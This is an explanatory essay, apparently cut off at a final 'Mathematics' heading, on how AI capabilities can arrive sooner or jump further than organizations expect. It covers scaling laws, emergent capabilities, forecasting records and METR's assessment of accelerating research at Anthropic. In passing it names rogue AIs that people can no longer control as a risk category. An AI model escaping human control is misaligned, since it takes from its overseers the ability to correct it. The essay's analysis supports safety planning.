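# Unexpected Developments in AI Progress as an Organizational Risk

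## The argument that AI progress can outrun an organization's preparations

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) choose their tests, safeguards and limits on use based on what they expect their systems to be able to do. If a system can do something dangerous sooner than the company expected, or gains far more ability in one step than its predecessors did, the right tests and safeguards may not exist yet. Governments that write laws about AI face the same problem. A *capability* is something an AI system can do, whether or not its developer intended it or knows about it. Developers measure capabilities with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare systems.

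*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written by three researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, sorts the dangers into four categories: malicious use, the AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use is deliberate harm done with AI, and the AI race is competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems. Organizational risks are accidents at the organizations that develop and run AI, and rogue AIs are systems that people can no longer control. The paper discusses surprising progress under organizational risks, in a passage that begins "Accidents are hard to avoid because of sudden, unpredictable developments." The argument therefore applies even to laboratories that are neither reckless nor hurried. The paper's section on organizational risks opens with the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl,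 Three Mile Island and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military facility, all of which, in the researchers' view, happened without much competitive pressure.

The passage draws on an idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex that accidents in them are inevitable. Their parts interact in ways that no designer can fully foresee, and where the parts are also tightly coupled, trouble in one spreads to the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, a maintenance tag covered the lights that showed the position of certain valves, and the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is in a worse position than nuclear power because it lacks the kind of well-tested theory that reactor engineers have. They conclude that organizations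 should try above all to stop accidents from growing into catastrophes. Unexpected progress adds another difficulty, because an AI laboratory keeps replacing its system with a new one whose abilities nobody has yet listed, while a reactor stays roughly the same as its crew learns to run it.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Experts often misjudge when a technical breakthrough will come.
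2. AI has surprised experts before.
3. New capabilities can appear while a system is in training, and its developers may not notice.
4. It is hard to control a system without knowing what it can do.
5. So even a careful organization will find accidents hard to avoid.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples for the second premise. The first is from 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. They write that many experts had thought this was still many years away, but they cite no survey or dated forecast, so the size of the error is unclear. It is also unclear what the experts should have learned from the match. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took it as a sign that fairly general methods reached further than he had thought. But in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*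 (2017), he grants that others could just as well decide that Go had been easier than it looked. That had been much of the lesson of chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with techniques that did not carry over to other problems.

The other example is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Models of this kind turned out to reason in several steps and pick up new tasks while in use, although nobody had deliberately taught them to. The paper also says their scores on existing tasks often jump without warning when developers put more resources into training, but other researchers dispute this.

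The third premise is backed by little argument beyond an illustration, whose caption includes the warning that "dangerous milestones may be crossed without our immediate knowledge." The premise is still plausible, because developers train a language model on a very general objective and test it for particular abilities, so an ability nobody thought to test for can go unnoticed.

The fourth premise, which connects surprise to danger, is only that control is difficult in such a case, not impossible. A laboratory can restrict a system it does not understand, for instance by keeping it off the internet. But it needs some estimate of what the system can do to decide how strong the restriction must be.

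### Two kinds of surprise

The passage treats two claims as one, though they need different evidence. The first is about *early arrivals*, in which a system reaches a capability sooner than forecast. The second is about *jumps*, in which the gain between successive models is well above the earlier trend. Either can happen without the other. Capabilities arrive early without a jump when progress is smooth but faster than everyone predicted. A jump can also follow a long stall, so that a model reaches a capability on the date forecasters predicted.

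All the historical examples in the passage, and the paper's account of AlphaGo, concern when advances happened. Only the remarks on language models address jumps. The paper's claims about the Wright brothers and nuclear physics, even if accurate, therefore give no reason to expect jumps in AI.

The paper also argues that it often takes years to discover severe flaws in a technology. Manufacturers put lead in paint and gasoline, and doctors prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness, before anyone understood the harm. In AI, researchers found a weakness in KataGo, another Go program that plays far better than people, and human amateurs who knew the trick could then beat it consistently. AlphaGo surprised observers by how much it could do, whereas KataGo had a weakness in an ability they had taken to be complete. These problems call for different remedies, because slow release gives people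 time to find hidden flaws, but a capability that arrives early leaves little time to prepare.

### The historical examples

Hendrycks and colleagues introduce their historical examples by saying that experts often "significantly underestimate the time" a breakthrough will take. In each example, however, an expert overestimated the time, believing that the breakthrough was further off than it was or impossible. The argument plainly depends on overestimation, so the slip does not weaken it, but a reader who takes the sentence literally will misunderstand the point.

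The first example is powered flight, which the Wright brothers are said to have predicted was fifty years away only two years before they achieved it. Wilbur alone made the prediction. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*, he confessed to having told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Time magazine gives the figure as a thousand years and places the remark shortly after the brothers had tested a glider. The story is probably true in outline, but it rests on Wilbur's recollection, after he had succeeded, of a private comment made seven years earlier, and not on a forecast written down at the time.

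The second example needs more correction. In the October 2023 text of the *Overview*, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismisses as "moonshine" the idea of extracting energy from nuclear fission. He cannot have done so. He spoke in September 1933, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did the experiments that revealed fission in December 1938. (An earlier version of the passage had "atoms" in place of "nuclear fission", which was right.)

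His claim was also narrower than the single word suggests. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists received the discovery, quote him as ruling out atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The report in the London *Times* lacks that phrase. According to *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, he was talking specifically about the method John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used, firing a beam of protons at atoms, and he was right about it. Badash and colleagues report that a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts when it split, but only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters put in roughly six million times as much energy as they got out.

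Rutherford may not even have believed his moonshine remark. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defense. In a 1936 lecture he singled out slow neutrons as a new possibility. The historian John Jenkin, whose view Backreaction reports, thinks Rutherford deliberately played down the prospect of nuclear energy because he feared a nuclear weapon. Badash and colleagues are less sure what the conversation with Hankey amounted to. If Jenkin is right, the remark should not count as a failed forecast, because it was not Rutherford's honest view.

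The *Overview* then says that the physicist Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Szilard had only the idea that the process could sustain itself if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, and he knew of no such element. Historians also disagree about the date. Badash and colleagues describe him as first taking a different scheme to Rutherford's laboratory, where he got a cool reception, and turning to neutrons afterwards, which probably took more than a day. He filed for patents in 1934 and wrongly expected beryllium to work. At the end of 1938 he was ready to give up, and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. A month later, after hearing about fission, he cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter. The first reactor ran on December 2, 1942, nine years after the "moonshine" remark.

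The third example, Enrico Fermi, holds up best. Early in 1939, when Szilard urged him to keep fission research secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him, he put it at 10 percent. The "90 percent confidence" in the *Overview* is the implied probability that a chain reaction was not possible. Less than four years later, Fermi was in charge of the first reactor.

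This one outcome does not prove that Fermi's estimate was bad, because events given a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. He also changed his mind within weeks, once experiments showed that splitting uranium gave off neutrons. Organizations can learn more from Rabi's reply that 10 percent is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi's estimate was defensible, but he was wrong to treat it as zero when deciding whether to take precautions.

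The date of the first atomic bomb also depended on what governments did. In April 1939 Niels Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". The United States then spent two billion dollars on building one. Forecasts that assume the present level of effort, including forecasts of AI progress, can fail because someone decides to fund more.

### What the examples can and cannot show

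Even with these corrections, the examples show that people at the forefront of a field can be badly wrong about how close a breakthrough is, but they cannot show how often this happens. Hendrycks and colleagues chose cases in which the breakthrough came early and left out those in which it came late or never.

Many early forecasts about atomic energy expected progress too soon. Badash and colleagues report that in 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycle lamps. A few years later, newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. In January 1933, almost ten years before the first reactor, an interview with Karl Compton, the president of MIT, led to a headline that science was now ready to harness the vast force of the atom. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made the opposite error. In 1924 he guessed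 that usable atomic energy would come after travel to the moon, but it came 27 years before. Someone could therefore pick examples from this one technology to argue that forecasters expect progress too soon or too late.

Yudkowsky, who also uses the Wright, Rutherford and Fermi stories, concedes that people were right to call powered flight decades away when it still was. He argues that not knowing how to do something feels the same fifty years before the breakthrough as two years before, so an expert's sense of distance is little evidence of how far away it is. He adds that progress depends on whoever knows most, and that everyone outside the leading project is judging from worse information. This argument is stronger than the anecdotes because it offers a reason for the errors. However, it supports wide uncertainty in both directions and does not by itself make early arrival more likely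 than late arrival. Finding out which is more common in AI requires collecting dated forecasts and checking all of them, including the unremarkable ones.

### From a wrong forecast to a missing safeguard

A wrong forecast of AI progress can cause harm if an organization needs a safeguard before it is ready. The time an organization needs to build and test a safeguard before relying on it is called *lead time*.

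Suppose a laboratory tracks the *time horizon* of its models, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, here 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. The laboratory's current model has a time horizon of 4 hours. The laboratory believes that a model with a horizon of 32 hours could break into a company's network unaided, and it wants a safeguard ready before a model reaches that point. The horizon has been doubling every six months, so the laboratory expects to reach 32 hours after three doublings, or 18 months. The safeguard takes 12 months to prepare, so if work starts today, it should be ready six months before it is needed.

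If progress is twice as fast, with a doubling every three months, the capability arrives in month 9. The safeguard is still not ready until month 12, so the model has the capability without the safeguard for three months. The table adds two variations.

| Invented case | Capability arrives | Safeguard ready | Unguarded for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress as forecast | month 18 | month 12 | no time |
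| Progress twice as fast | month 9 | month 12 | 3 months |
| Twice as fast, and work on the safeguard starts in month 6 | month 9 | month 18 | 9 months |
| A jump from 4 hours to 32 in month 6 | month 6 | month 12 | 6 months |

If the forecast is *T* months, the lead time is *L* months and progress runs *s* times as fast as expected, a safeguard begun immediately leaves a gap of *L* − *T*/*s* months whenever that number is positive. In this example, there is a gap if progress is more than 18/12, or 1.5, times as fast as forecast. The third row shows a laboratory that delays its start because it has six months to spare. It then plans to finish exactly on time, so any error in the wrong direction leaves a gap.

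The last row shows why jumps need to be distinguished from early arrivals. When progress is merely fast, the laboratory's models reach 8 hours in month 3 instead of month 6, so it has a warning and can redo the forecast with six months left. A jump comes without warning because every measurement up to month 6 fits the old trend.

In either case, the laboratory can delay the model's release until the safeguard is ready. This removes much of the risk, although outsiders could still steal the model and staff could still misuse it. The laboratory must also know that the capability has arrived. If its tests do not cover breaking into networks, it may release the model in month 9, believing it has until month 18 to prepare the safeguard.

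## Why gains in capability are hard to predict

The laboratory in the invented example planned on its models improving at the same pace as before. Such a forecast can fail because test scores change unevenly even when the underlying improvement is steady, two training runs of the same design turn out differently, developers find a new method, or research speeds up.

### Steady improvement and sudden scores

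A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Developers measure its error, called the *loss*, by how little probability it gave to the word that came next. Loss falls smoothly as developers add training text, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates the loss to these quantities. In one common form, the loss equals *E* + *A*/*C*^*b*, where *C* is computing power, *E* is the error that no amount of computing power would remove, and *A* and *b* come from measurements on small models. A developer can train several small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

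A safety team needs to know whether the model can do particular tasks, such as planning an intrusion into a company's network. Researchers have no equally reliable formula for predicting scores on such tasks, and simple arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. Suppose a task takes ten steps, one mistake ruins it, and the grader gives no partial credit. A model that gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, completes the task with probability *p*^10. It succeeds 11 percent of the time if *p* is 0.80, 35 percent if *p* is 0.90, and 60 percent if *p* is 0.95. If *p* is 0.50, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 200 such tasks. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the model lacked the ability, even though it got each step right half the time.

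In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues pointed out that larger language models did well on some tasks where smaller ones did no better than chance. They called these abilities *emergent capabilities*, meaning that larger models have them, smaller models lack them, and nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models' scores. Hendrycks and colleagues were referring to such findings when they wrote that scores often jump without warning.

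Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from how researchers had scored the tasks. Giving credit only for a perfect answer makes gradual progress look sudden, as in the ten-step example. A finer measure, such as the number of correct steps or the probability the model assigned to the right answer, often shows gradual improvement instead.

The reply accounts for many of the curves, but it should only partly reassure a safety team, because some harmful tasks are all or nothing. An intruder who gets past nine of ten defenses has not broken in. A finer measure lets a laboratory track success per step while the final score is still near zero, but small errors in predicting that rate lead to large errors in predicting the final score. If the laboratory expects a rate of 0.90 on a ten-step task and the true rate is 0.93, the model will succeed 48 percent of the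 time instead of 35. The example also treats every mistake as final, so a model that learns to notice and correct its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

### How often scores follow a law

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how common the irregular cases are by checking whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study followed a simple curve as loss fell. They did on 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, moved up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to fit, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Only the last pattern is a jump of the kind Wei and colleagues described, so sudden gains account for only part of the 61 percent of tasks that lacked a dependable curve to extend.

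A task could also change category when researchers changed the setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found that three showed different trends between the groups. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores moved up and down in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups' setups differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models' losses were too similar to reveal one. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one test, switching from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may remove some of these problems, since neural networks were also once notoriously hard to train.

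Chance also affects how capable a model becomes. Before training, a developer sets the model's parameters to random values determined by a number called the seed. Repeating a large training run with many seeds costs too much, so researchers usually plot one run at each size and cannot tell how much of the result was due to chance.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, kept the cost down by using small models. They trained them from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. But a researcher with one run at each size might see a sudden leap, if a run failed at one size and succeeded at the next, or might see a smooth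 rise. Both patterns appeared with the same data and settings.

A second experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, in versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers to random values and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10 percent, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above 25 percent, the score a model would get by guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model reached that level consistently at 10 percent.

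The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing grading cannot fully explain the jumps. The results are also evidence against a fixed size at which an ability appears, because some models succeeded while others of the same size failed. The addition task did have a minimum size, below which no run succeeded, but most runs succeeded only at a much larger size.

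These models are tiny by current standards, and the MMLU experiment largely measures whether a model learns to answer in the required format. But if the largest models behave the same way, the best available forecast of a new model's ability is a probability, and a laboratory that trains the model once sees only one of the possible outcomes.

Other researchers have had more success with prediction. Krajewski and colleagues reported in 2025 that accuracy on several popular benchmarks can be extrapolated from computing power under controlled conditions, with the ratio of training text to model size held fixed. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used much messier data. They collected results for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks to estimate how high a score developers could reach with a given amount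 of computing power in the initial training. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve to models from one period so that 98 percent of models should fall below it, then checked it against models from the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98 percent.

This result is useful, but the test was easier than the one a safety team faces. Each check tested predictions only three months ahead, and only at amounts of computing power that both the older and the newer models had used. The checks therefore show that the curve stayed stable for a while, but not whether it would hold for a model larger than any before. The scores were also not very hard to predict. Across all six benchmarks, a flat line that ignored computing power missed by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve.

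The optimistic and pessimistic findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues track the best results from many developers, where one unlucky training run hardly matters, while Zhao and colleagues track individual runs. It may therefore be easier for a government watching the whole industry to predict the top score on a familiar benchmark than for a laboratory to predict what its own next model can do.

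### New training methods

All of these curves assume that developers keep training models in roughly the same way. In the work of Zhang and colleagues, the benchmark that fit worst was a set of difficult mathematics problems, where the attainable score kept rising even among models given the same amount of computing power in initial training.

The likely reason is *post-training*, the training that a developer does after a model has learned to predict text. One form is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Zhang and colleagues found that models without post-training came close to the best scores on tests of knowledge but fell far below them on mathematics and following instructions, where a better method had much more room to raise results. A new kind of training could raise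 the whole curve, and analysts using this approach would find out only when the next group of models scored higher than they had predicted.

OpenAI's o3 similarly raised the record on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Its makers designed the problems so that a guess has less than a 1 percent chance of being right. The best score before o3 was 2 percent, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, had scored about 25 percent.

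A scaling law for loss could not have predicted this gain, because the gain came from what OpenAI did after the model had learned to predict text. OpenAI had released an earlier reasoning model, o1, three months before, so the method was publicly known, but outsiders had no track record from which to judge how much more of the same training would help. All-or-nothing grading may also have made the gain look more abrupt than it was. If a FrontierMath problem took ten steps, a rise in success per step from 68 to 87 percent would lift the score from 2 to about 25 percent.

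Forecasters can also expect too much of a new method. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, regularly estimates their time horizons. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that these were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can increase its spending on a method very quickly while the method is a small part of the budget, but much more slowly once it is a large part. Anyone who assumed that tenfold growth would continue would then forecast too much progress.

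### When research itself speeds up

AI models now write code and help run experiments at the companies that build them. If better models help researchers produce the next ones sooner, progress will speed up, and a forecast based on the old rate will underestimate it even if nobody invents a new training method.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited METR to look at its internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating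 AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public measurement behind this conclusion is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

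The real uncertainty is wider than that interval, which Brinsa explains covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. An unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later speedup look larger.

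It is harder to tell from public models alone whether this was a single jump or a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at those models could see one step up with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise the old rate of progress. Adding the recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting acceleration more plausible. Outsiders did not have those models' scores, and the result surprised many AI forecasters.

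METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said AI had let the team try many experiments that people used to skip because each took a day or two to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

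If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, and only the algorithmic part has sped up. Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, assuming computing power supplied between a third and half of earlier progress. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

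Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each, then doubling the rate through labor alone takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also make the easiest discoveries first, so the labor needed keeps growing. Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labor, and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

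In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated an average gain of about twelvefold in their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, but some colleagues at METR disagree. None of these numbers directly measures how much faster Anthropic produces better models.

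It is also unclear whether the acceleration will continue. Each improved model could speed up work on the next, but harder problems and limited computing power for experiments tend to slow that work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

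Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

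The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 is large for planning. In the invented example, if the laboratory's models improved 1.9 times as fast as it forecast, the dangerous capability would arrive after about nine and a half months instead of 18, two and a half months before the safeguard was ready. At 1.4 times the forecast rate, the capability would arrive after almost 13 months, when the safeguard had been in place for less than a month.

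## How forecasts of AI progress have compared with outcomes

Until 2021, little evidence suggested that forecasters underestimated AI progress. In July of that year, an analyst checked 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. According to Open Philanthropy, the analyst found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress too soon. Forecasts made since then have more often erred by underestimating progress.

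### The MATH contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best model scored 6.9 percent at the time. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the actual score was 50.3 percent. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50 percent until 2025.

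The forecasters also predicted a score of 57 percent on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but the actual result was about 68 percent. They slightly underestimated progress in recognizing actions in videos. They overestimated progress only on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can correctly classify pictures altered to fool them.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck, because the record-breaking result came out on the day the forecasts resolved. A day earlier, the best score was about 7 percent and the forecast would have been too high. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a prediction without that limit. The group gave only about a 25 percent chance of a score above 50.3 percent by 2026.

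Forecasts for the second year were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts, listing improvements that might raise the scores, such as larger models and better prompting. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, close to the middle of his range, and the MMLU result was also well within the range he gave for it. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the Metaculus forecasters did about as well, but the Hypermind forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU score. A Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8 percent at the end of 2024.

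### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions). *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the tournament's organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far. On three benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, while the experts gave 24.6 percent.

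The largest surprise came at the Olympiad, a contest for high school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent.

The timing of the Olympiad gold medal was also partly luck. The contest usually has two hard problems out of six, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 contest had only one, which was exceptionally hard. The models failed that problem and won gold by solving the others. A more typical set of problems might have delayed the medal, though probably not for long, because several systems got full marks in July 2026.

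The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not come from general pessimism about technology.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and another that assumed no change. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule. This does not show that a laboratory should just extend its charts, because the 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, and many asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on both kinds of question. They would have done badly on MATH, where the best score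 stayed near 7 percent and then rose to 50 percent in a single day.

### A survey that came close

The best evidence that people can forecast AI benchmarks comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they expected far faster progress than the public did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

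| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
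| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |
| OpenAI raises its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high" | medium | 30% chance | it did |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than the jump from 2 to 40 percent suggests, because the organizers updated the starting figures within weeks to include OpenAI's o3. The RE-Bench result came from a model tested on five of the seven problems, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher.

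The respondents did worse on two questions that matter for safety. Many who underestimated Cybench scores had not extended the existing trend, and others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. On biological weapons, several argued that models would struggle to devise a truly new threat, which was right as far as Epoch AI knows. But OpenAI's "high" rating also applied if a model gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and the respondents had not expected models to do that so soon. The reasoning behind their 30 percent forecast was flawed, although one event cannot prove the forecast itself wrong.

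Outdated information explains part of the revenue error. The $4.7 billion figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' true total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

### Forecasts for 2026

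The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80 percent success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Less than three weeks after the survey opened, the record had risen by about 1.6 of the 1.9 hours that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

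*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast of the 50 percent time horizon that also soon looked too low. In January 2026, the longest time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up recently, Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra was guessing more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

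No measurement had exceeded the January forecast when Cotra abandoned it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Still, if the estimate of 12 hours was right and the time horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 68 hours ten months later. To reach 100 hours in that time, it would have to double about every 3.3 months.

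In August, Cotra scored ten forecasts about particular tasks. Half had been given an 80 percent chance of happening in 2026, and half a 20 percent chance. AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, a little ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on schedule in making videos and organizing events. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), published on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, estimates that overall progress was 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. Cotra cautions that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

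The writer Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of the panel. He forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

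In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) attributes many of his errors to forecasting a rate of progress about halfway between the old rate and the new one. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster rate would last. It continued, so his midpoint forecasts were too low. Cotra's January forecast, a little above the long-run trend, had the same weakness. A midpoint forecast is reasonable when either trend might hold, but a laboratory that plans its safeguards around one will have them ready too late if the faster trend continues.

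### Mathematics

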